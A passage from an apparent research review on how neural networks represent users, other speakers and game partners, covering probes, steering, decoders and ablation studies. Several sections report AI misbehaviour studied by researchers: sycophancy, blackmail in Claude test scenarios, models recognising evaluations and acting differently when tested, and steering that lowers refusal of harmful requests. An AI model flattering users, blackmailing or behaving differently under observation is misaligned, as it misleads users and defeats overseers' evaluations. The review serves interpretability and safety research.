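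The system then tried to improve the models' answers by training a small classifier to recognise from the activations whether a prompt was WK, PB or AB, and multiplying the outputs of the matching heads by a factor above 1. On facts not used to develop the method, accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Telling the models in the prompt which kind of answer to give added at most 3.1 points. These gains from amplification are weak evidence that the heads were correctly identified, since the largest was in Pythia-410M, where no set of heads had met all the requirements.

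### Layers in CoSToM

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, looked for whole layers, and used dialogues instead of stories about belief. In one set, two people bargain over food, water and firewood. The researchers ran one copy of a model on the dialogue, took its activations at a chosen layer and inserted them into a second copy. The second copy then had to answer questions about what each person believed, wanted or intended. The other set consists of attempts at persuasion. These are some of the accuracies:

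| Source of the activations | Llama-3-8B: a negotiator's wants | Llama-3-8B: intentions of the person being persuaded | Qwen2.5-7B: intentions of the person being persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None inserted | 39.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Layer 0 | 37.4% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Layer 6 | 39.0% | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Layer 10 | 22.4% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Layer 15 | 8.4% | 34.7% | 88.4% |
| Layer 24 | 2.4% | 8.6% | 79.5% |

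The researchers conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. This is surprising because probes usually find beliefs in the middle layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations still contain the dialogue almost word for word, so the second copy can work out the answer itself. This would explain why accuracy at layer 0 is so close to the model's normal accuracy. Accuracy may fall at later layers because the activations are no longer in a form the second copy can use, even if they contain more about the people than before. For intentions in Qwen2.5, accuracy falls only slightly until quite late in the network.

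Asking who spoke first, or which items the speakers mentioned, would help distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy on these questions followed the same curve, the method would have found the layers from which the text can still be read, not the layers that represent mental states.

The second stage, which Li and colleagues call steering, is a form of training. The second copy answers questions about the speakers, and the researchers use its errors to adjust small sets of added weights in the early layers of the first copy. They then use the adjusted activations to generate the next line of dialogue. The method is meant to correct failures like the paper's opening example, in which a model correctly identifies that its partner wants firewood but offers water. They report better social reasoning and better dialogue. This shows that early layers are a useful place to add information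 about the speakers, but the models may not have kept such information there before the training.

### How removal can mislead

A unit or head may have several functions. If the same head retrieves Sally's belief, the wording of a quotation and the value of a variable in computer code, removing it damages all three abilities. If a test has only one control task, and that task does not use the head, the head could look specific to belief. Removing only part of the head's output, such as a single direction, may separate the functions, but the researcher is then studying subspaces instead of components.

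Removing a part that matters can also have little effect, because another part takes over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that head A adds 3 units of log odds in favour of "basket", head B adds 1, and the rest of the network subtracts 0.5. If B adds 2.5 units when A is removed, the total falls by only 1.5 units.

| Removed | Log odds in favour of "basket" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 |
| Head A | 2 |
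| Head B | 2.5 |
| Both | −0.5 |

When two attention heads back each other up, removing either one leaves the model's answer unchanged, and only removing both changes it. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would therefore conclude that neither is needed. A model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs to test, and a backup might involve three or more heads.

The function may also be spread over so many parts that none of them matters much alone. In Mechanist's results, three heads were enough to account for PB answers in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, but it took the 25 highest-ranked heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. If this trend continues in larger models, removing one head at a time will reveal less and less about the systems people most want to check.

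## Representations of the person in the conversation

Researchers know what fictional characters such as Anna and Bob believe because they invented them. A deployed chatbot talks to real people, whose minds are unknown both to it and to the researchers. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 70 and scared. Since antibiotics kill viruses, can I take some for my flu?" The user's age is a trait, like gender or education, while fear and the wish to get well are states. The user also has a false belief, that antibiotics kill viruses.

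User models are a conversational system's internal representations of the person it is talking to. They can represent mental states, such as a fear, a wish or a belief, as well as traits, such as age. Age is not a mental state, so a network can represent it without modelling a mind. But much of the early research was about traits, because these are easier to label.

### Traits on a dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-13B-chat. They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they used language models to generate 13,900 synthetic ones, with instructions to give the user a particular trait, such as being male. GPT-4 then classified the trait from the text, and its answers matched the assigned label in 88% of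 conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

To read a trait, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and trained a probe on its last token. The best probes were right in 94 to 98% of held-out conversations. But the added sentence prompts the model to state the trait, so the model may have worked it out only at that point. A second set of probes, trained at the end of the user's message, avoided this problem and still reached 91 to 96% accuracy.

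The second set of probes was also better for steering. For each trait, the model answered 30 questions twice, with its activations pushed towards opposite values, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the values correctly for 93 to 100% of questions, compared with 80 to 93% for the first set and 50% for guessing. In one case, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but answered that there were no direct flights when the researchers pushed the activations towards low status.

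Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed these readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six messages it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always showed a college-educated adult woman would have scored at least 82%, because all the participants were adults with a degree and 11 were women. The dashboard's mistakes are more informative than its score. It showed one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him, so the reading matched how the model was treating him even though it was wrong about his gender.

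### What the model assumes about the user

A tool meant to explain a chatbot's behaviour should be judged against what the model assumes about the user, even if the assumption is false. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call this assumption the model's revealed belief. To measure it, they add a question to the conversation whose answer depends on an attribute of the user, such as country of residence. If the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. A second language model judges how probable it is that each of several such answers assumes the attribute, and the average of these probabilities is taken as the revealed belief.

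The choice of question can bias the result, so a revealed belief may reflect the question as much as the user model. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama-3.1 models almost always made the main character female. For the 70-billion-parameter version, Choi and colleagues found no questions they could use on real conversations without strong bias.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, get their labels by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They cover 13 attributes, including intent and emotional state as well as traits. Their method looks for a small part of the activations that is enough to reproduce the answers:

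1. Ask the model about the user after a conversation and record its answer probabilities b.
2. Take the vector h at the end of the conversation and compress it to 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. Give a second copy of the model only the question, and add Bv to its activations.
4. Adjust the matrices A and B so that the second copy's probabilities b̂ match b, by minimising Σ b log(b/b̂).

The second copy does not receive the conversation, so any information it has about this user must come through v. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting v towards a different value of an attribute changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute. The same kind of shift in the full activations changed 21%, and a random shift changed 13%. However, the shift in v also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, so the attributes are not fully separate in the user model.

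Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on messages that begin with an explicit cue about the user. The Llama probes scored 0.99 on similar messages (1 is perfect) but only 0.43 on natural conversations. The labels in the first test recorded what the cue conveyed, while those in the second recorded what the model answered, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a probe that detects age well from "I'm 70" may be of little use when the user only mentions grandchildren.

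### What the user wants

In one experiment, Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's user vector from "adversarial" towards "benign" while the model processed harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%, although the requests stayed the same. Changing the user's gender had about as little effect as a random push. The researchers conclude that refusal depends partly on the intent the model attributes to the user.

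Intent is a mental state, but the direction may represent something simpler, such as how dangerous a text looks. It points almost the same way as the directions for hostility, distrust of AI and low tolerance for errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. More than half the training texts were adversarial prompts from a collection of attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the rest were ordinary conversations. Keeping the request fixed does not rule out this explanation, because steering could make the same request look less dangerous. A better test would vary the motive behind the same request. A parent with a good reason and someone who wants to hurt a neighbour might use exactly the same words to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the direction represents intent, it should distinguish the two once the conversation has made their reasons clear.

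What users want also matters for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they would like to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the user's state of mind. In these descriptions, the most common two-word phrase for questions about personal conflicts was "seeking validation". The researchers also had models score each user on nine scales, such as how much the user wants emotional support, and trained probes to predict the scores from activations. Steering along the probes' directions changed how sycophantic the models were.

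Most of the directions had the predicted effect, but the one for wanting objectivity had the opposite effect. Either the model reacts oddly to users who want objectivity, or the direction does not represent what its label describes. People found the descriptions only moderately convincing. When annotators chose the best of three descriptions, which the model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, they picked the top-ranked one more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

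Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect a more objective answer to the same question from an AI than from another person. A model trained on conversations between people may therefore wrongly predict that its user wants comfort.

### What the user knows or wrongly thinks

By using the word "since", the user with flu takes it for granted that antibiotics kill viruses, without stating it as a belief. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines how well models reject false presuppositions about politics. Rejecting one shows that the model has detected a false claim, but not that it represents the claim as something the user believes, since it could correct the same sentence in an encyclopedia.

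One of Cheng and colleagues' nine scales measures whether the user is right. This comes closer to belief, but it leaves out what the user is right or wrong about. It also depends on the model detecting the error. One dataset they used consists of questions that contain false beliefs about cancer. Google's Gemini gave the user the highest possible score for being right on one of these questions, which was about travel after bowel surgery.

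Most work on users' false beliefs studies how they affect the model's answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed beginner or advanced expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. If the models were weighing how much the user knew, we would expect an expert's opinion to count for more. The models seem to treat the opinion mainly as a suggestion in the text, though they could still represent the user's expertise without using it here.

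*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports this view. When a supposedly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. An intervention that reduced sycophancy also made models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. The mechanism it disrupted therefore seems to handle new information from any source.

The choice of comparison matters here too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) criticises an earlier search for attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying, which compared correct opinions with incorrect ones. Heads that respond differently to the two could be responding to truth rather than to the presence of a user's opinion. The probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predict how strongly a model leans towards the user's wrong answer while it reasons. In one of the models tested, Falcon-H1R,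 simple classifiers that used only the words of the reasoning outperformed the probes by 8.7%.

A false-belief task for users would have to separate the user's belief from the truth, as the cup story does for Anna. After the message about antibiotics, the model should represent "antibiotics kill viruses" as the user's view and "they don't" as the fact. To test whether the model uses its representation of the user's view, a researcher could have it write the user's next message. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes this technique for finding out whether a model anticipates what follows its own answer. The imagined user should still ask for antibiotics if the assistant has only recommended rest, but not if it has explained the mistake. The researcher could then swap the part of the activations that seems to hold the user's belief and see whether the user's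 next message changes while the model's own answer about antibiotics stays correct.

### Ground truth for a real user

A user's beliefs halfway through a conversation are much harder to establish than facts such as their age, because people don't always notice their own assumptions and asking about them can change them. Researchers therefore often use simulated users. In *KnowSim* (2026), a language model plays a user who has a status for each relevant concept, such as "unaware", "struggling" or "knows well". The simulated user cannot bring up concepts it is unaware of, and it makes realistic mistakes with those it is struggling with. A good explanation raises a concept's status by one level, and the status never falls. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) records simulated users' memories, thoughts and feelings and treats them as ground truth.

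These records would make convenient labels for probes, but the simulator may not behave as the records specify. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) sets a useful standard for simulated students. A student with a particular misconception should switch to the right answer only when the teacher's feedback addresses that misconception. A student that switches after any feedback is just going along with the teacher, whatever misconception the researchers assigned it. Real people also forget things and understand them partly, and a status that can only rise doesn't represent this.

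What the model attributes to the user often matters more for a safety check than what the user really thinks. Asking the model directly gives labels for these attributions, but the question, like the sentence in the dashboard study, may prompt an inference that the model would not otherwise have made. The best evidence comes from what the model does without being asked about the user, such as refusing a request or explaining a term.

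### Searching without a list

All the methods so far start with a list of attributes. A model might also represent something about the user that nobody thought to put on it. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for this. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary:

f_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of the i-th element, f_i is how active the element is, and c is a constant vector. The dictionary can contain many more elements than h has numbers, but for any one text almost all the f_i should be zero. Training adjusts e_i, b_i, d_i and c to minimise the average of

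L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Each d_i has length one, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the f_i tiny and the directions very long. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with a squared error of 0.3 and two active elements, at strengths 3 and 2, has a loss of 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8. One with an error of 0.05 but ten active elements, with a total strength of 12, has a loss of 0.05 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.25, so training pushes the network towards the first, which has fewer active elements.

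The training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each element represents. Usually, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which the element is most active and describes what they have in common. Another model can then check the description by using it alone to predict how active the element will be on new texts. Descriptions based on the strongest examples tend to make an element seem more specific than it is, because an element with a clear meaning at high activity can respond to all kinds of things at low activity.

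Suppose an element has the label "user is confused". The most active texts probably contain words such as "confused" or "I don't get it", so the first step is to separate the words from the state of mind:

| The user's message | Is the user confused? | Does it mention confusion? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm confused about why the loop stops at 5." | Yes | Yes |
| "So the loop stops at 5 because 5 is odd? But 3 is odd too." | Yes | No |
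| "My pupils are confused by loops. How can I help them?" | No | Yes |
| "Thanks, the loop works now." | No | No |

An element that represents a confused user should be active on the first two messages and inactive on the others. It should also be inactive when the assistant is confused, or when a clear-headed user asks about a confusing text. The researcher then needs to test it on ordinary conversations to find out what share of its activations are false alarms. If 5% of messages come from confused users, and the element is active on 80% of those and 2% of the rest, it will be active on 4% + 1.9% = 5.9% of all messages, and about a third of those activations will be false alarms.

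Finally, strengthening the element should make the model explain things more simply or ask what is unclear, and should do so more than strengthening other elements by the same amount. If the model is writing the user's next message, that message should sound more confused. Even an element that passes all these tests wouldn't show what the user is confused about. It also wouldn't pick out the user with flu, who is wrong but not confused.

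A dictionary can also help to explain an existing probe. Because ĥ is a sum, a probe's score breaks down in the same way:

w·h = w·c + Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·(h − ĥ).

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to separate what a probe detects from what drives a model's behaviour. Its main example is probes for instructed deception. If a probe for a user's expertise gets most of its score from an element of the autoencoder's dictionary that represents formal prose, the probe is probably detecting style. The part of the score that the dictionary fails to explain can be large.

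### Decoders that answer in words

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* (2024) introduced this method, which resembles training models to answer questions about pictures. Choi and colleagues used it to study what models represent about users. They first paired system prompts that reveal one of 80 user attributes, such as that the user exercises a few times a month, with user messages for which the attribute matters, such as a question about daily calories. They kept the 78,964 pairs for which Llama-3.1-8B's answer showed that it had used the information.

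The decoder begins as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is. The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with those recorded from the user's message, and train the decoder to answer correctly. They leave out the activations from the system prompt because the decoder could read the attribute directly from them. Researchers can then ask the decoder about attributes it was not trained on.

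On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with at most 26% for asking the model directly. But if men and women were about equally common, always answering "male" would have done roughly as well as the decoder. Most of the attributes tested were traits, so these results provide little evidence about whether such a decoder could read a user's beliefs.

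A decoder of this kind can report what the text makes plausible rather than what the model has inferred. One of Choi and colleagues' example users starts the day with a bowl of kimchi stew. Like the second copy in the CoSToM experiments, the decoder could infer that the user is Korean from the words preserved in the activations, even if the original model had not. Comparing the decoder's answer with the revealed belief would not detect this, because the decoder started as a copy of the same model and is likely to make the same guesses from the same words.

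Interventions can show whether a decoder is reading the model's assumptions about the user or only the text, because they can change those assumptions without changing the text. Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea) that made the model treat the user as living in that country. When they strengthened these neurons, the decoder's answers changed along with the model's behaviour, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the decoder was using more than the text.

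In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the model's activations until a decoder reported a different user attribute, then checked whether the model treated the user accordingly. It usually did when the decoder received activations from all layers. When the decoder received only a middle layer, the model's behaviour changed much less. The two decoders had been about equally accurate at reading the attribute, so their accuracy did not predict this difference.

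Newer decoders are designed to limit this freedom. The decoder in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) must first translate the activations into a short list of readable concepts, then answer from that list. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, described in a report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, need no questions or labels. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and mentioned users' traits, such as gender and occupation.

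According to the report, this training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. If "a worried nurse" helps the second model reconstruct the activation, "a worried nurse from Leeds" might help equally well, even if Leeds is invented. Researchers could delete or change one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets no worse, the activation does not support that claim.

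### The emotions of two speakers

Emotion is a useful test of whether a model represents the user's mind separately from others, because the user and the assistant often should express different emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. Each resulting vector was active on texts that conveyed its emotion, even when the text didn't name it.

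These vectors can respond to the user's situation even when the user's mood stays the same. One message reads "I feel really great right now" and mentions a dose of Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active in late layers, although the user was just as cheerful. The vector reflects the danger, which the user has failed to notice, so a monitor that treated it as the user's emotion would wrongly label the user as terrified.

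To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the user and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotions during the user's turns and during the assistant's turns. The vector for the user's fear during the user's turn closely resembled the one for the assistant's fear during the assistant's turn. Each was almost at right angles to the vector for the other speaker's fear during the same turn. The current speaker's emotion therefore has a separate representation from the other speaker's.

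The vectors distinguish whoever is speaking from whoever is not, rather than the user from the assistant. The researchers got similar vectors when they replaced the user and the assistant with people who had ordinary names. Following the user's fear throughout a conversation would therefore require switching vectors with every turn. In a conversation among three people, "the other speaker" would not identify whose emotion it is, so another part of the network would have to track that.

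It is also unclear how much the other-speaker vectors represent the other person's feelings. The researchers think the vectors partly reflect how the current speaker might react. During the assistant's turn, the vector for a frightened user could mean something like "reply to somebody who is frightened". That is close to a model of the user's fear, but it could also be a plan for what to say. The main steering experiments do not settle the question because they concern the assistant's own behaviour, including blackmail and sycophancy.

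Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting representation of a character's emotion that stays active even when the emotion has no bearing on the current words. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe identified the correct emotion from a set of 15 in 76% of cases when the character was hiding it and 39% when the character was discussing a neutral topic (chance is about 7%). But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little to do with emotion, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

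The model may instead leave the information at earlier words and retrieve it when needed, much as in the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe. Another of the study's experiments fits this explanation. A text described one person as calm and another as not calm, then later referred to the calm one as "her". At "her", the vector for calm became active again in the later layers.

### Recognising a test

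Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiments because the final version recognised the scenario so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In a study of this ability, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked them which was which. A model that gets this right might represent somebody who wants to find out how it behaves, or it might recognise a type of text, as it would recognise a recipe.

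Some signs of a test are in the form of the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models detect that someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages, which researchers often do in safety tests. A model could detect this because the style differs from its own, without representing who made the change or why.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. They can report less confidence about their own behaviour, reason more often and be less suspicious of requests that might be harmful. The effects vary with the model and the person. The lower suspicion might mean that the models attribute good intentions to these users, and it does not suggest that they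 think the users are setting traps. But a name is a trait, and it could change a model's answer through what the model has read about that person, without any inference about what the person wants now.

Whether a model represents the tester's intentions or only the format is a question for matched texts:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants to test the model | A safety benchmark with multiple-choice questions | A researcher posing as a customer |
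| The person wants something else | A student who pastes in an exam question | A real customer |

A direction that represents the format should separate the two columns, and one that represents the person's purpose should separate the two rows. The conversation with the researcher who poses as a customer has to contain some clue, such as a forwarded e-mail about the experiment, because otherwise no reader could tell it from the real customer's conversation. The real customer's conversation needs a similar e-mail about something else.

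A more demanding version would vary what the tester hopes to learn. One tester might want to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and another whether it refuses harmless ones. If the same internal state appears in both cases and has the same effect, it probably represents little more than "this is a test". A model that represents the tester's aims should predict different follow-up questions from the two testers. It could also represent the tester's false belief that it hasn't detected the test. Deliberately behaving well for the tester's benefit would make most sense if the model represented this belief, but a model that has only learned to be careful with anything that looks like a benchmark wouldn't need to represent it.

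## Models of other players in game-playing networks

In a game, the other player can be a program, so a researcher can record its goal, what it has observed and the route it has planned at every step. These records provide exact labels for probes, whereas nobody can look up what a chatbot's user believes. The researcher can also replay a game with only the partner's goal changed. Because the network under study is also a player, an intervention can show whether the network acts on its model of the partner, which the experiments with stories did not test.

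The belief labels are exact only if the partner acts on the recorded information. A program that stores a map and uses it to plan its route has something like a definite belief about where things are. If the partner is a trained network, its beliefs may be as hard to establish as those the researcher is looking for.

### A partner and a wall

Suppose a network plays alongside a partner that collects fruit. The partner starts in the middle of the bottom edge of a room. A wall with a gap at one or both ends runs across the room, and behind it are an apple in the top left corner and a pear in the top right. Earlier rounds gave the network evidence of which fruit this partner prefers. The partner always takes the shortest route.

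| Gaps in the wall | Partner wants the apple | Partner wants the pear |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Steps left | Steps right |
| Left end only | Steps left | Steps left |
| Right end only | Steps right | Steps right |

When a room has gaps at both ends, the partner's goal and its next position always go together, so a probe trained to predict the goal could be reading the next position instead. To check, the researcher can apply the probe, without retraining it, to rooms with a single gap. A probe that reads the next position will be right in only two of the four cases, while one that reads the goal should stay accurate. The researcher should also swap the positions of the fruit in half the rooms, because otherwise a partner that wants the apple will always end up in the top left corner.

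This test does not require the network to represent a belief. A test for belief needs a partner whose information is out of date, like Sally's. Suppose the partner looks over the wall from a platform before it walks to its starting place, and the apple and the pear change places either while it is watching or after it has left. With gaps at both ends, its first step is:

| | Partner saw the change | Partner missed the change |
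|---|---|---|
| Wants the apple | Right | Left |
| Wants the pear | Left | Right |

A network that assumed the partner knew the facts would be wrong in every case in the right-hand column. The researcher could then train a probe to predict where the partner thinks the apple is. The single-gap rooms separate this belief from the partner's next step, and partners who want the pear separate it from the partner's destination. The logical problem remains, because the network might just store where the apple was when the partner left the platform, without representing the partner's belief.

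To test whether the network uses the belief, the researcher would change the relevant part of its activations and let the game continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an action also changes the history that later decisions depend on. An experiment that measures only the next move can therefore miss much of the effect.

### Networks built to predict other players

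*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an influential early network trained to predict how agents would move around a small grid with walls and coloured objects. One part of ToMnet turned each of an agent's past games into a list of numbers and added the lists together to describe the agent's character. A second part summarised the current game so far. A third used both summaries and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's behaviour.

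In the false-belief test, each agent could see only a 5 × 5 window of squares around itself and had to reach a star before collecting its favourite object. When the agent reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the objects changed places. ToMnet received the whole grid, including changes the agent could not see.

Agents had to move away from a blue object they wanted, towards stars at different distances. If an agent could see the object move, it became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. If the object moved out of view, the agent's next move stayed the same. ToMnet predicted this pattern, though its predicted effect faded gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the agent's field of view.

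The gradual fading suggests that ToMnet may have learned that distant changes have little influence on an agent's next move, without representing what the agent believed. When the researchers trained it on agents with windows of different sizes, it inferred from past games which agents could see further and adjusted its predictions. It therefore didn't apply one fixed distance to all agents, but it could still have estimated a distance for each agent. A test with screens that hide nearby objects would distinguish whether its predictions depend on distance or on what the agent can see.

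ToMnet made similar predictions even when every object in its training games was still where the agent had last seen it, so that it had no examples of false belief to learn from. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a model of others' beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents, and they do not specifically credit ToMnet's design. The distance shortcut would also explain this result. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) instead attributes the success of a variant, ToMnet-N, mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief scenarios.

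Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to output estimates of where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these estimates. But the estimates were a separate output of the agents' memory and did not guide the agents' moves, so they are weaker evidence of belief than a map that a program uses to plan its moves.

The study did include something close to an intervention. ToMnet's descriptions of agents without memory unexpectedly fell into two groups. When the researchers gave ToMnet the average description of each group in turn, it predicted that one kind of agent would explore clockwise and the other anticlockwise. However, the researchers varied the agent's supposed character, not its beliefs.

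Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a successor whose estimates of beliefs and desires researchers can edit directly. It predicts where simulated pedestrians are going on a map with 24 destinations of six kinds. Every destination is open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe certain ones are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, and the simulator supplies the right answers during training. The final part of the network predicts the destination using only these estimates and a summary of the current walk.

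Replacing the estimated preferences with a different kind of activity shifted the predicted destinations to match. Marking a destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs lowered its predicted probability, though Doering and colleagues describe the effect as complex. This may be because the summary of the walk stays the same, so a pedestrian who was already approaching the destination still seems to be heading there. The researchers used a simulator because real movement data lack labels for beliefs and desires, which are needed to distinguish a model of mental states from a model of the behaviour that accompanies them.

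In other designs, too, researchers define the categories in advance. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) learns from labelled intentions, such as a partner's intention to pick up an onion. Success with such labels shows that a network can learn to predict mental states that researchers have defined, but not that other networks do so without being trained to.

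### Networks that nobody told to model anyone

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. Each agent was a simple random machine with a few hidden states. The transformers received the symbols the agents exchanged, but not the hidden states that produced them.

The best way to predict such a sequence is to keep a probability for each hidden state. The "beliefs" in the paper's title are these probabilities, so they are the predictor's beliefs about the agents, not the agents' beliefs about anything. If the agents start independently and the predictor receives all their actions, the joint probabilities remain a product,

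P(state of agent 1, state of agent 2) = P(state of agent 1) × P(state of agent 2).

The predictor can keep a separate list of probabilities for each agent instead of one joint list. In one experiment, each agent had nine combinations of hidden state and latest action. For three agents, a joint list needs 9³ − 1 = 728 independent numbers, while separate lists need 3 × 8 = 24. The predictor's activations varied mainly along about 24 directions, the number needed for separate lists.

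In an experiment with two agents, linear probes recovered both agents' lists almost perfectly. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that held one agent's list with the same part from another sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new list implied. This is unusually direct evidence that a network tracks two agents separately and uses the result, although the researchers could not steer some of the other processes they tried this way.

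The separation can break down when the predictor receives only one agent's actions. In another experiment, the best predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight, and the trained transformers also used more dimensions. A search for a separate subspace for each player might therefore fail in a game where players cannot observe everything their partners do, even if the network tracks every player.

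*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, and the only lasting reward was for soup. It had a memory of 128 numbers that it updated at every step. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, and the network could send its partner instructions about which job to do.

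The network tended to give new partners the job they were faster at. Probes on its memory could not predict a partner's speeds at the start of a game but became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one of opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the network assigned the new partner to the other job.

Probes did much worse on networks that had equally varied partners but could not assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that a network learns to model a partner's abilities when it can use that information. But a network that assigns jobs may also store its own past instructions. If it usually tells partners who serve quickly to serve, a probe could predict a partner's speed from those instructions, which a network that cannot assign jobs does not have.

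The probes also used the network's memory averaged from the start of the game up to a given moment. Suppose one number in the memory is 1 when the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise. Its value at a single step reveals little about the partner's speed, but its average over 100 steps shows how often the partner acts, even if the network never computes that rate. Probing the memory at single steps would avoid this problem, as would randomly overriding some of the network's instructions to separate the partner's speed from the job the partner has been doing. The researchers suggest transplanting a memory from one game into another, which could show whether the network uses the stored information.

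In a further experiment, networks that could not see their partners delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for networks trained with a single partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. They must have adapted to something, but it may have been how quickly ingredients arrived, which an unreliable conveyor belt could vary in the same way. If the networks model their partners, they learned to do so without any human data, so leaving such data out of training, as some safety proposals recommend, may not prevent networks from learning to model others.

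Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for representations of other agents' goals rather than their abilities. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. For each agent, they trained probes to predict which landmark each of the others would end up at. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and did better than probes on the agent's raw observations.

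An earlier version had given misleadingly good results because the agents had favourite landmarks. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful games, so a probe could predict its destination without using the activations. The researchers removed this bias by randomly reordering the agents in each game. Having favourites also made the agents worse at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. When two programs with fixed destinations left only an agent's least favourite landmark free, the group covered all three landmarks in 5% of games or fewer.

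The probes' remaining success need not involve goals. The agents had no memory and did not observe one another's velocity, so they could not know which way the others were moving. But they could work out which landmark was nearest to each of the others, which is a good guess about where that agent will end up. The probes were above chance at the first step, which fits this explanation. A layout in which an agent is closer to one landmark but already moving toward another would test it, provided that the network can observe the movement.

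### Skill in chess models

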